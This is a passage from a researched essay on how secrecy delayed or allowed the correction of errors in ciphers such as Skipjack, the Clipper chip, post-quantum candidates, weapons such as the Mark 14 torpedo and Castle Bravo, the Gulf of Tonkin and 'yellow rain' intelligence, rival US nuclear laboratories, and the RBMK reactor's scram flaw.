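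The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998, which let outside researchers test the panel's judgement. Biham, Shamir and their colleagues published their first observations within a day and soon had efficient attacks on a version with 16 of the cipher's 32 rounds. In 1999 Biham, Biryukov and Shamir published an attack on 31 rounds that was only slightly faster than trying every key. Nobody has published a generally accepted attack on the full cipher, although its 80-bit key is now too short for new systems.

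Skipjack's safety margin was thin. The cipher uses 320 XOR operations to encrypt a block, and the researchers found that if just three were removed, a personal computer could break the weakened version in seconds. The NSA may have been lucky, but its earlier work on differential cryptanalysis makes it more likely that it understood precisely how much protection the design needed.

Skipjack therefore shows that a closed group can design a sound cipher and that cleared reviewers can judge it accurately. It is weaker evidence that such reviewers can find errors, since the cipher had no known serious ones. The NSA also had good reasons to make Skipjack strong. The government used it to protect some of its own messages, and the stored keys gave investigators access without weakening the cipher.

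The panel's interim report covered only the cipher, but the known fault was in the Clipper chip's system for giving investigators access. Each chip sent an extra block of data with a call so that investigators could identify the chip and recover the key. A 16-bit checksum was supposed to show that this block was genuine. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the checksum was too short to prevent forgery. It had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could get a false block accepted and keep the encryption while shutting investigators out.

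Blaze found this while testing a prototype device, without knowing how Skipjack worked. His result became public in June 1994, about four months after the government adopted Clipper as a standard. The NSA did not dispute the finding but argued that people who wanted to avoid wiretaps had easier ways to do it.

The fault threatened the government's access to calls rather than the privacy of callers, so the NSA had a strong reason to prevent it. But an outsider with a working device reported it first, because he could test this part of the system from outside.

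### Ciphers that were public from the start

Published designs often fail too. In December 2017, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published 69 entries in a competition for ciphers that could withstand quantum computers. Researchers broke the first ones within days.

In 2023 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein counted 33 of the 69, or 48 percent, that had failed to provide the minimum security required, including those that failed only in their smallest version. Cryptanalysts had broken 21 of these by the end of the first round in January 2019, about thirteen months after publication, and the other 12 after that.

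Bernstein had entered the competition himself and has often criticised NIST's handling of it, so he is not a neutral observer. He found that NIST had not picked out the safer designs. Of the entries that survived the first round unbroken, 25 percent had since failed, compared with 36 percent of those NIST chose for the second round. That could be because attackers concentrated on the designs most likely to become standards.

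The entrants included many of the world's leading cryptographers, and almost half of their designs were faulty. A company that designs a cipher in secret should therefore expect a substantial chance of a serious mistake, unless its designers and reviewers are exceptionally good.

Some of the public failures also took a long time to find. SIKE, an entry based on a method published in 2011, survived several rounds, and in July 2022 NIST kept it for further study. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven announced an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

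The attack on SIKE relied on a 1997 theorem in pure mathematics. Cryptographers had studied SIKE's underlying method for eleven years without seeing how the theorem applied to it, which suggests that the people who knew the method best shared a blind spot. The fault thus went undetected for longer than the A5/1 cipher stayed secret.

Other researchers extended and sped up the attack within weeks. SIKE's designers soon acknowledged that it was insecure and should not be used. NIST had not yet made SIKE a standard, so it was not built into telephones around the world that would then have needed replacing.

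## How did secrecy hide faults in weapons and mistakes in intelligence?

Outsiders found the faults in secret ciphers once they could take apart a phone or a radio. They can rarely get hold of a torpedo, a warhead or an intercepted message, so insiders usually have to find the mistakes themselves. The time this takes varies enormously, as the dates of five cases from the Second World War and the Cold War show:

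| Case | Error | Detection | Reporting | Acceptance | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boron in German graphite | January 1941 | April 1941 | April 1941, to the army | February 1942 | None during the war |
| Mark 14 torpedo: depth | Before the war | October 1941, in part | Early 1942 | August 1942 | From August 1942 |
| Mark 14 torpedo: exploder | Before the war | By March 1943 | 1943 | June 1943 | September–October 1943 |
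| Castle Bravo bomb test | Before March 1954 | 1 March 1954 | At once | At once | After the test |
| Gulf of Tonkin intercepts | August 1964 | By early 2001 | 2001 in secret, 2005 in public | December 2005, in part | Too late to affect the war |
| "Yellow rain" | September 1981 | April 1983 | 1983 | None by 2001 | None by 2001 |

The table leaves out a sixth case, the W47 missile warhead, because its designers' account of the fault gives no dates.

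### German graphite

In Quist's account, only the Germans mismeasured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, examined the wartime reports and concluded that both sides mismeasured it.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen packed graphite bricks made by Siemens into a sphere and measured how far neutrons spread through it. Neutrons spread further when the graphite absorbs fewer of them. Physicists express the chance that an atom will absorb or scatter a neutron as an area, in units called barns. The area for absorption is 1/(3N²σₛL²), where L is the distance the neutrons spread, N is the number of atoms per unit volume and σₛ is the area for scattering.

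Bothe calculated an absorption cross-section of 9.2 millibarns (thousandths of a barn) from a diffusion length L of 36 centimetres and a scattering cross-section σₛ of 4 barns. He then burned some of the graphite and found that impurities in the ash accounted for 1.7 millibarns, so he attributed the other 7.5 to carbon. The modern figure for carbon is about 3.2 millibarns.

Part of the gap came from the scattering figure, which physicists at Columbia University had measured in 1935. Using 4 barns instead of the correct 4.93 made the absorption look about a fifth too high. The rest came from boron. The graphite contained only about seven boron atoms per million, but each absorbs more than 200,000 times as many neutrons as a carbon atom. Much of the boron escaped as gas when Bothe burned the graphite, so he did not find it in the ash.

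Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist in Göttingen, reported the boron in April 1941, three months after the experiment. But the German army circulated reports on a need-to-know basis, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. The army had accepted the result by February 1942 but concluded that nobody could in practice make purer carbon, and the physicists concentrated on heavy water instead.

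The Americans had almost the same trouble. Enrico Fermi used nearly the same wrong scattering figure. He also burned his own graphite in January 1941 and found less than half the absorption he expected from its boron content. His colleague Leo Szilard guessed that boron was escaping as vapour, but a physicist at one of their suppliers thought any such loss would be small. The Americans got past the problem largely because an oil company in Pennsylvania happened to produce unusually pure coke, the raw material for graphite.

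Publication might still have helped Bothe. In April 1940 Fermi obtained 3.0 millibarns for carbon, and he kept the result secret at Szilard's urging. Park and colleagues think Fermi came so close to the modern value only because of errors in his experiment, but his figure would have given Bothe a reason to suspect the graphite. Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski, in Cambridge, overestimated the value much as Bothe had, and the Allies eventually checked their figure against Fermi's.

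Even with the right number, Germany would probably not have built a graphite reactor. Siemens graphite contained about twice as much absorbing impurity as the worst graphite Fermi's team considered, and German steelmakers were already short of coke. Park and colleagues therefore regard the German decision as rational. If they are right, secrecy helped an error persist in a rival group, but the error mattered much less than Quist thought.

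Historians working in the open then also made a mistake. In a 1967 interview, the physicist Werner Heisenberg blamed Bothe's result on air between the bricks. Many later accounts repeated this, although the historian Mark Walker had warned against taking Heisenberg's claims at face value. Park and colleagues calculated that just 1 percent of air would have raised the absorption from 7.7 to 17.7 millibarns, which does not fit Bothe's measurements.

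### The Mark 14 torpedo

American submarines began firing torpedoes at Japanese ships in December 1941, so the US Navy should soon have learned whether they worked. It still took almost two years to fix the Mark 14, which had three serious faults:

- It ran about ten feet too deep. The Naval Undersea Museum explains that live warheads were heavier than the dummy ones used for practice.
- Its magnetic exploder, which should have detonated under a ship's keel, often went off early. According to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series from the University of Houston, it worked in North American waters but failed in the Pacific, where the Earth's magnetic field is different.
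- When the torpedo hit a ship's side, the mechanical trigger often bent instead of setting off the warhead.

Hackaday's *The Mark 14 Torpedo* (2020) reports that the torpedo's exploder was so secret that the navy never printed its manual and locked the original in a safe.

The military history blog Weapons and Warfare reports that prewar tests in October 1941 first suggested the Mark 14 torpedo ran four feet too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands. Crews then noticed the problem on patrol and complained to the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the navy's weapons.

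According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the navy announced the ten-foot error in August 1942, eight months after the United States entered the war. The order to disable the magnetic exploder came eighteen months after entry, and a repair for the contact exploder came after twenty-one. The Naval Submarine League adds that Pearl Harbor did not have enough modified firing pins for all its departing submarines until mid-October 1943.

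Much of this delay came in getting the faults accepted. The Bureau blamed the crews, and some senior officers dismissed reports of duds as captains' excuses, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, a submarine commander in the Pacific, forced the Bureau to admit the depth fault in 1942 and had to fight it again over the exploder in 1943, according to Defense Media Network. Many captains left port with the magnetic exploder switched on, as ordered, then disabled it without permission once they were out of sight of land.

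The evidence was also confusing. Some torpedoes worked perfectly, and others ran so deep that they passed under the target, which left the contact exploder untested. Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss* describes how new faults kept appearing as the navy fixed the old ones. Captains could not be sure what they had sunk. In 1942 submarines in the Pacific fired 1,442 torpedoes and their captains claimed to have sunk 211 ships, but the total fell to 109 when it was later checked against Japanese records.

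Secrecy was only one cause of the torpedo failures. The Naval Undersea Museum says that the navy had little money for tests before the war and feared using up its small stock of torpedoes. The Naval Submarine League thinks more thorough tests with live warheads would have given submarines a reliable torpedo from the start. The exploder's secrecy also can't explain the depth fault, which was in a different part of the torpedo. The older Mark 10 torpedo entered service in 1915, but the Bureau didn't warn until January 1942 that it also ran too deep, by four feet. Secrecy probably made the exploder harder to diagnose because few people could study it, but thrift and pride seem to have contributed more to the failures.

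### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test named Castle Bravo. Its designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but it produced 15 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. The website Nuclear Weapon Archive puts the designers' best guess at 6 megatons and their expected range at 4 to 8, so the actual yield was almost double the top of that range.

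The bomb used a new solid fuel, lithium deuteride. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* reports that 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6, the form the designers were counting on. They expected the rest, lithium-7, to contribute little. But the fast neutrons in the explosion also split lithium-7, producing tritium, which fuelled further fusion.

Other physicists might have warned the designers if they had seen the calculation, but only people with access to the design had a reason to question it. The explosion exposed the error within seconds, and no official could blame it on the crew. Few secret projects produce such a clear result. For example, scientists argued for years about the results of underground tests of the X-ray laser, a proposed defence against missiles.

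Detecting the error this way did great harm to other people. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Secrecy may also have made the public slower to learn about the danger. Quist, in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, writes that unnecessary secrecy about fallout from tests in the 1950s and 1960s probably did much to damage the Atomic Energy Commission's credibility.

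### The W47 warhead

A stored warhead can develop a fault that nobody notices until someone inspects it. In *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) describe what went wrong with the W47, the warhead of the Polaris missile that American submarines carried. All three worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed the W47.

A warhead is "one-point safe" if accidentally setting off its conventional explosive at a single point will not cause a nuclear explosion. Livermore had not achieved this for the W47 when the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1958. It couldn't develop a safer design without more tests, so it added a mechanical safety device that had to move out of the way when the warhead armed itself.

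The device later corroded and did not finish arming in many of the warheads that staff sampled. A large fraction of the W47s would therefore have been duds, and the number was growing as the warheads aged. After testing resumed in 1961, Livermore replaced the W47's primary, the fission bomb that triggers the main explosion, with a safer one and checked the new design in a nuclear test.

Miller and colleagues opposed tighter limits on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to publicise faults that a laboratory would normally keep quiet. They reported that a third of the weapon designs that entered the stockpile since 1958 later needed nuclear tests to resolve problems. In three-quarters of these cases, nuclear testing had also revealed the problem. Experts had considered each weapon adequately tested when it entered service.

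The W80, a cruise-missile warhead designed at Los Alamos, had passed its non-nuclear tests, even at low temperatures, and computer models predicted that it would work. When the designers exploded one in the cold, just before deployment, the primary, its first stage, produced only a small fraction of the expected energy, too little to set off the main explosion. In 1987 they still couldn't reproduce the failure in a simulation from basic physics.

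Some critics thought these problems arose because the laboratories deployed weapons before testing them thoroughly. Miller and colleagues replied that nobody could afford to test a warhead in every condition it might encounter. Either way, the designers' own reviews had missed serious faults that physical tests later exposed.

The fault in the W47 is hard to blame on secrecy. A political decision had stopped the tests, and the corrosion took time to develop. Outsiders could not have inspected the warheads, and announcing that many were duds would have shown the Soviet Union how weak the American threat was. Secrecy did delay public knowledge of such problems. Miller and colleagues wrote that many of the facts in their report had never appeared in an unclassified publication before.

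### The Gulf of Tonkin

Intelligence analysts often judge events they cannot repeat. On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two days later, the US Navy reported a second attack. Congress responded with a resolution that gave President Lyndon Johnson broad authority to widen the war in Vietnam.

The NSA historian Robert Hanyok later studied the intercepted North Vietnamese messages and concluded in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* that the second attack never happened. He also found that the way the intercepts were presented had denied the Johnson administration a "complete and objective narrative" of that day. The National Security Archive, an independent research group at George Washington University, wrote in its summary of his findings, *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and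 Intercepts*, that analysts had made the intercepts "fit the claim" of an attack.

The NSA published a partial rebuttal, *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), by its director of policy, Louis Giles. He found Hanyok's case against a second attack convincing but disputed some of Hanyok's other statements. Hanyok replied in the agency's own journal with *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). If analysts deliberately left out contrary messages, this was not an honest mistake, just as the weakness in the mobile data cipher GEA-1 was probably intentional.

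Hanyok's study appeared in the NSA's classified journal in early 2001, more than 36 years after the event, and the public had to wait almost five more years. History News Network reports that the researcher Matthew Aid asked for the study in April 2004 and went to *The New York Times* when he learned that senior officials were trying to block its release. The newspaper reported that they feared comparisons with the faulty intelligence behind the Iraq war. An NSA spokesman denied any political motive and said the agency had wanted to publish Hanyok's raw material as well. According to NSA's *Gulf of Tonkin*, the agency released the first documents on 30 November 2005.

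Secrecy clearly caused the last of these delays, but its role in the first 36 years is less certain. Giles noted that many historians already believed there had been no second attack, so outsiders had reached the right conclusion without the intercepts. But they could not show how the agency had handled its evidence, because only people with access could compare the original messages with what officials had received.

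Haste and politics also contributed to the original mistake, since officials were dealing with a reported attack on American ships. An open review would have come too late to affect the first decisions, but it could have informed the debate during the years of war that followed. Many people at the NSA had access to the evidence and could presumably have done the same comparison long before Hanyok, but they had little to gain from proving their own agency wrong.

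### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US Secretary of State, accused Soviet-backed forces of using toxins as weapons in Laos and Cambodia. Refugees had described a yellow substance that fell like rain, and some handed in leaves and bark with yellow spots. Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, argue that the spots were bee droppings and that the government never had credible evidence of toxin attacks. Both took part in the dispute, but they rely heavily on declassified government documents.

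American officials had held samples since 1979. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, looked at one under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several other countries confirmed this. The US government disclosed the finding in November 1982, ten months after the British discovery.

Officials then said the pollen was part of the weapon. They said its grains were the right size to stay in the lungs, where the toxin would be especially dangerous, and an intelligence analyst called the weapon a "very clever, clever mixture". The Harvard Crimson's *Bumblebees or the Soviet Union* (1983), an interview with a supporter of the bee explanation, describes the Army's view that communist forces were taking pollen collected by insects and adding toxin to it.

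Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found evidence against this theory in early 1983. The pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia, and no two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf. A weapon made in a Soviet factory should have been more uniform. In April, after a workshop on the problem, two participants telephoned Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild bees in Thailand. From their description, he recognised the spots as bee faeces.

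Nobody yet knew whether Asian honeybees could produce anything like rain. In March 1984 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, Seeley and a Thai bee expert saw a swarm drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more within minutes. The bees flew too high to see easily, which may explain why people on the ground blamed aircraft.

The bees did not explain the fungal poisons, called trichothecenes, that a University of Minnesota laboratory had reported in samples from the alleged attacks, including 143 parts per million in one. The US Army's laboratory and Porton Down tested portions of that same sample and found none. The Army laboratory went on to find none in any of 251 samples. Meselson and Robinson suspect contamination, because the Minnesota laboratory had worked with much larger amounts of these poisons for years. An internal report from 1987 also listed positive results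 for 24 of 146 people who served as controls.

Government analysts answered these objections by saying that the toxins had decayed before the later tests, and that the attacks had mostly stopped by 1983, when more careful investigators arrived. Meselson and Robinson reply that the pure toxins are stable, so those in the leaf samples should have survived. They also argue that the toxins should no longer have been detectable in the refugees' blood. An Army experiment on monkeys found that a blood test could reveal the poison only within about six hours, but the refugees had given their samples weeks after the alleged attacks. In a letter criticising the Minnesota work, Seeley, Nowicke and colleagues added that nobody had produced a medically confirmed victim or a chemical shell.

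Secrecy hid some of the best evidence against the yellow rain charge. A team from the State and Defense Departments spent three years in Thailand checking refugees' stories. One man who claimed to have seen attacks "with his own eyes" admitted that he had only heard about them. In November 1985 the team reported that the information about yellow rain in Laos was too incomplete or implausible to support any conclusion. The government never acknowledged that finding in public, and critics learned of it only from declassified telegrams.

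Politics was probably a bigger obstacle to correction than secrecy. A retired CIA officer recalled that his colleagues in the region had found no credible evidence either, but that analysts and senior policymakers in Washington "did not like the answer we gave them". The critics had also made their case in public by the mid-1980s, yet the United States had still not retracted the charge almost twenty years after Haig's speech (Tucker 2001).

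The bee explanation had been in an open journal since 1977. The year before, people in the Chinese province of Jiangsu had reported yellow rain, and some thought aircraft had sprayed poison on them. Scientists from Nanjing University found local pollen in the spots and concluded that swarms of bees had dropped them. Western investigators learned of their article only in 1983, when a British academic told Porton Down about it.

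## Can rival secret laboratories correct each other?

A second team of cleared designers can check the first team's calculations, even though outsiders can't take the warhead apart. Since 1952, the United States has had two laboratories that design nuclear weapons, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California. Both belong to the classified community that Westwick studied, and each employs people who could do the other's work. They have caught some of each other's mistakes, but officials did not always hear about the criticism or act on it.

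### Why the United States founded a second laboratory

Los Alamos had no American rival when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Edward Teller wanted the United States to respond with a hydrogen bomb and thought Los Alamos was doing too little to build one. He lobbied the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, for a competing laboratory. The Commission resisted until the Air Force supported the idea in late 1951 and the physicist Ernest Lawrence offered a site, according to Livermore's own account, *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (Science & Technology Review, 1998). The new laboratory opened at Livermore in September 1952 with 123 staff.

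Teller mainly wanted faster progress. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a study that Congress ordered, adds that a second laboratory would explore different designs and make shared blind spots less likely. Livermore's first designs, tested in 1953 and 1954, produced so little energy that some observers mocked them as "fizzles". The study's committee took these failures as a sign of fresh thinking. That interpretation is generous, but the two laboratories did work differently. *Warhead politics*, an MIT thesis on their joint history, describes how they followed different strategies despite having almost identical missions. According to Washington Monthly, Los Alamos scientists considered Livermore radical and potentially dangerous, while Livermore scientists thought their rivals stodgy.

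For the next forty years, the laboratories settled many of their arguments with nuclear tests. They held more than fifty formal design competitions. They reviewed each other's work less often and less formally than they do now, but when a test failed, they shared the results to find the flaw. Sandia, a third laboratory, designed the non-nuclear parts of the weapons.

The competitions led to much smaller and lighter warheads. This is good evidence that rivalry encouraged invention, but little evidence of how many errors the rivals found. The committee also had no single-laboratory programme from the same years for comparison.

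### The X-ray laser

In the 1980s, Livermore scientists tried to turn the energy of a nuclear explosion into an X-ray beam that could destroy missiles in space. The work was part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme, often called Star Wars. The weapon's military value depended on the beam's brightness, meaning how much power it concentrated in one direction.

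Brightness was hard to measure. The laboratory set off a nuclear explosion under the Nevada desert and recorded an extremely brief pulse, so intense that it interacted strongly with the instrument measuring its power. None of the known critics doubted that the device had produced a laser beam, but they questioned its power.

The *Los Angeles Times* made the dispute public on 12 November 1985. According to its editorial the next day, *Shadow Over 'Star Wars'*, Los Alamos scientists had warned that the measuring device had a serious design flaw, and an internal review at Livermore had found the same. Livermore's managers were nevertheless going ahead with a $30 million test, because a new device would have taken six months to a year.

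In December, thirty members of Congress asked the Defense Secretary to postpone the test (*30 Members of Congress Urge Delay of ‘Star Wars’ Laser Test*, Los Angeles Times). The Pentagon refused, saying the next test would address the last one's technical problems (*Congressmen’s Effort to Delay Laser Test Rejected by Pentagon*, Los Angeles Times).

The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, largely supported the Pentagon. Its report *SDI Program* (1986) found that past tests had measured the beam's power inaccurately, but it found no "design flaw" and no need to delay the test. Livermore scientists had themselves raised questions about the data, and the programme had rearranged some of its instruments. The auditors could not explain why they rejected the term "design flaw" because the explanation was classified,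 so readers had to take that conclusion on trust.

The auditors also interviewed everyone the newspaper had named as a reviewer or critic. All of them were working on the programme or peer-reviewing it, and they generally supported it.

Livermore had corrected its figures before the public heard about the problem. Programme officials presented results to the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization in June 1985 and returned with revised data in July. But the newspaper had reported that a classified review cast doubt on the programme's claims as early as August 1984. If that review identified the same fault, the correction took about eleven months, close to the median of ten months between the first PubPeer comment on a paper and its retraction.

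The larger question of whether the laser could ever be a weapon took longer to settle. The National Academies credit Los Alamos with showing that the concept was infeasible but don't say when. In July 1992 the Energy Department cancelled the last scheduled test under a new policy that limited nuclear tests to making weapons safer and more reliable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Test Is Quietly Canceled* (1992). The cancellation therefore doesn't show that officials had accepted the scientific criticism.

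### What Livermore told policymakers

A rival can more easily challenge a measurement than a claim made in a private letter. Teller, who worked at Livermore, wrote directly to senior officials about the laser, and his colleague Lowell Wood briefed the director of the CIA. Roy Woodruff, the associate director responsible for the programme, thought some of their claims were too optimistic and technically wrong. He resigned from that post in October 1985 and later filed a grievance alleging that Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, had retaliated against him.

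GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) compared the disputed claims with what Livermore's official programme had told the government:

| Claim | Woodruff's objection | Livermore's official position |
|---|---|---|
| Teller, December 1983: three measurements were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions | The agreement was only qualitative | In January 1984 Woodruff himself reported "excellent quantitative agreement" for two of the three |
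| Teller, December 1984: a far brighter laser might be possible in principle within a few years | Too optimistic, since no nuclear test had tried the concept | The programme soon adopted the brightness goal, without a date |
| Teller, December 1984: one laser the size of a desk could potentially destroy all Soviet land-based missiles | "Not impossible, but very unlikely" | In February 1986 Batzel told Congress that no data supported this |
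| Wood, April 1985: tests had reached a certain beam energy | They had not | The programme believed the figure until it corrected the test results that summer |

Teller wrote to the president's science adviser and to an arms-control negotiator, and Woodruff drafted a letter to each correcting what Teller had said. Batzel preferred that he not send them. Batzel thought the science adviser, a physicist who knew Teller to be a "technical optimist", would not misread Teller's letter. He objected to the draft to the negotiator because it discussed funding. Woodruff later gave both recipients his views in person. But he could not arrange a meeting with the CIA director, and he did not get his views to the national security adviser, who had received another of Teller's letters.

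GAO found that Woodruff and others in the official programme had made claims similar to most of those he criticised. The Livermore scientists it interviewed disagreed about whether the statements were accurate. The similarity weakens Woodruff's complaint but doesn't vindicate Teller and Wood, because GAO used the official statements as its standard without checking whether they were true. The comparison may only show that optimism was common at Livermore.

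The Energy Department also asked two physicists to investigate, the president of Sandia and a former director of Livermore who had helped to found it. They accepted that Teller and Wood were optimistic but concluded that both had spoken as individuals. The officials who received the claims said they had not been misled, which is only partly reassuring because they might not have known.

The rivals and Livermore's own reviewers therefore helped correct a measurement within the programme. But almost fourteen months passed between Teller describing the desk-sized weapon to the negotiator and Batzel stating that no data supported it, even though Woodruff had written most of the correction within five weeks.

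### Review without nuclear tests

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, so the laboratories lost their most decisive way to check their designs. Livermore had also gone without tests during the pause from 1958 to 1961. According to Science & Technology Review, its designers trusted the W47, their new Polaris warhead, despite untested changes, partly because they had modelled it on computers. The W47's safety device later corroded.

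Los Alamos and Livermore now simulate nuclear explosions with separate computer codes. They have also used different equations of state for plutonium, which describe how the metal responds to pressure and heat. If both teams get similar results from different assumptions, they have more reason to trust those results. If the results differ, the teams look for the cause, which is how they resolved some long-standing disagreements about plutonium.

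They also have formal procedures for challenging each other, which the National Academies describe:

- Dual revalidation: in 1996 and 1997, two separate teams began a full examination of the W76, a submarine missile warhead, including its design and test history. The laboratories later replaced this method with smaller reviews that seemed less cumbersome.
- Red teams: since 2003, the law has required a team from all three laboratories to attack the assumptions behind the annual assessment of each weapon.
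- Independent assessment: since 2008, the head of one design laboratory has been able to have the other's experts assess a weapon with their own models. They report directly to that director.
- Fault investigations: when inspectors find a problem in a stored weapon, independent teams review the evidence before the laboratory closes the case.

Reviewers often use a ratio, Q = M/U, where M is the margin by which a critical stage of the weapon should exceed its minimum requirement and U is the uncertainty in that margin. Suppose the designers calculate a margin of 20 units with an uncertainty of 5. The ratio is then a comfortable 4. If a rival team shows that the uncertainty is really 20, the ratio falls to 1, and the weapon might not work. Because the ratio depends heavily on expert judgement, reviewers need to be prepared to dispute the uncertainty.

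The committee visited all three laboratories and questioned managers and staff. Its members had security clearances and could see technical details. But the agency that runs the laboratories, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), paid for the study, and the laboratories chose the speakers. Senior managers from all three laboratories attended the meetings, and their presence may have discouraged staff from describing failures.

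The committee judged peer review at the laboratories "healthy and robust". Each laboratory took part in about 800 reviews a year, roughly half of them entirely internal. Yet the committee found few cases where a review had caused a major change of course, and no clear case where one had missed a problem. It attributed the small number of corrections partly to the quality of the designers, who often noticed their own mistakes while preparing for a review.

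The committee itself describes a mathematical error in a safety signal for arming a weapon, which Sandia's in-house reviews had missed. An outside reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had never worked on weapons systems, found it, and the Air Force then made changes to reduce the problem. This case makes it hard to accept the claim that reviews had missed nothing. Without nuclear tests, other missed errors may also have stayed hidden.

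The committee thought, however, that nuclear tests would have revealed few, if any, of the problems found in its examples of successful review. A test can show that a weapon fails, but analysis is still needed to find out why or to predict how it will age.

The committee was more worried about the future. Some of the case studies suggested that insiders can be too close to a project to see subtle weaknesses, and Sandia used few outside experts in its component reviews. Los Alamos and Livermore had no written rules for most reviews and had held no full design competition since 1992. The committee expected that in about a decade, no staff would be left with direct experience of designing or testing nuclear weapons.

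### Outsiders with clearances

The British reviewer's success suggests that an outsider can sometimes see what two rival laboratories miss. The American government often seeks defence advice from JASON, a group of independent scientists, many of them academics, who hold security clearances. Like the experts who reviewed the Skipjack cipher, they can examine secret work but could not necessarily have done it themselves.

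JASON's best-documented weapons review concerned pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. Plutonium changes as it ages, and the government needed to know when it would have to make new pits. Livermore and Los Alamos began a joint study in 1997. Its first results, announced in 2006, put the minimum pit life at 85 years, up from an earlier estimate of 45 to 60, according to the Arms Control Association.

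Congress ordered an outside review, and JASON examined the laboratories' assessment when it was nearly complete. According to NNSA, JASON concluded that most types of pit would last at least 100 years, and that the laboratories had proposed or begun fixes for the others. The laboratories' own research had already overturned the old official estimate. JASON supported this large change and, for most pits, set a higher minimum than the laboratories had. Another outsider may also have helped. The National Academies mention someone with experience of nuclear fuel, but none of weapons, who suggested a way to study ageing that both laboratories adopted.

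JASON has also contradicted senior officials. Defense Secretary Robert Gates argued that the country would probably need one or two new warhead designs that were safer and more reliable. The group found no evidence that ageing or life-extension work had made existing warheads riskier to certify, according to the Arms Control Association's *Scientists See Stockpile Lasting for Decades*.

JASON's advice on pits did not settle the matter. Its two-page letter *Pit Aging* (2019) called for the government to restart pit production "expeditiously", and NNSA used it to help justify its plans. The Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* contrasts this short assessment with JASON's full study of 2006. JASON's next full study, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), urged NNSA to carry out experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, before the 2030 financial year if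 possible and by 2035 at the latest, so any error in the current estimates could take years to find.

### Shared tools and competing interests

Los Alamos and Livermore are less independent than two unrelated organisations. The same government agency funds both, and the University of California managed both during the X-ray laser dispute. Even in the Cold War, when they designed competing weapons, both laboratories relied on the same Sandia group for radar and on another for neutron generators. More recently, staff have moved between the laboratories, and officials have encouraged them to share codes. Some observers told the committee that this could weaken their independence. A flaw in a shared code would affect both laboratories, and further checks with that code might never reveal it.

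Competing for money also gives laboratories a reason to promise more than they can deliver and to find fault with each other's work. The X-ray laser programme fits this pattern, but the evidence doesn't show that competition caused the optimism about it. Teller already had a reputation for optimism, and the programme's critics included people at Livermore.

In a contest to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which began in 2005, each laboratory criticised the other's design at a large meeting attended by NNSA and Pentagon officials. The criticism improved both designs, but it left lasting resentment between the laboratories and mistrust of NNSA. Livermore won, largely because its conservative design needed no underground test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Livermore is picked to build new H-bomb*. Congress cancelled the project before either side had built a prototype.

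The National Academies recommended that rivals discuss their criticisms privately before presenting their designs to officials. Directors who praised the independent assessments said the assessments worked because neither side won or lost. A motivated rival may search harder for mistakes, as Mitroff's study of the moon scientists suggests, but designers may listen more readily when funding doesn't depend on the answer. If the discussion is private, however, officials may not learn how serious a disagreement was.

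Even a correct criticism may not lead to a fix. Reviewers sometimes recommended changes that the Air Force or Navy did not make, perhaps because of cost or other priorities. In one case, reviewers at Sandia found that a component was deteriorating, but their analysis was not strong enough to persuade the production team to pay for a full repair.

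## Why was the RBMK reactor's shutdown flaw known but not fixed?

More than one group of experts worked on the Soviet RBMK reactor, as with an American warhead. The institute NIKIET designed the reactor, and the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy in Moscow directed the science. By February 1984, more than two years before the Chernobyl explosion, both institutes had warned in writing about the flaw in its emergency shutdown.

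### How a shutdown could raise the power

A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. Operators slow the reaction by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into the core. In an emergency, they insert all the rods at once, which engineers call a scram. In an RBMK, a scram could speed up the reaction for the first few seconds, a flaw known as the positive scram effect.

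The effect came from an attempt to save neutrons. Each rod moved in its own channel of cooling water, which absorbs neutrons. To keep water from filling the whole channel when a rod was up, the designers hung a section of graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons, beneath the absorbing part of most rods. The core was 7 metres high, but the graphite was only 4.5 metres long, according to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*. When a rod was fully up, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water at each end.

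During a scram, each fully raised rod acted in this order:

1. The rod began to move down at about 0.4 metres per second.
2. At the top of the core, the absorbing part entered and slowed the reaction there.
3. At the bottom, the graphite pushed out the 1.25 metres of water, which took about three seconds. Fewer neutrons were now absorbed there, so the reaction sped up.
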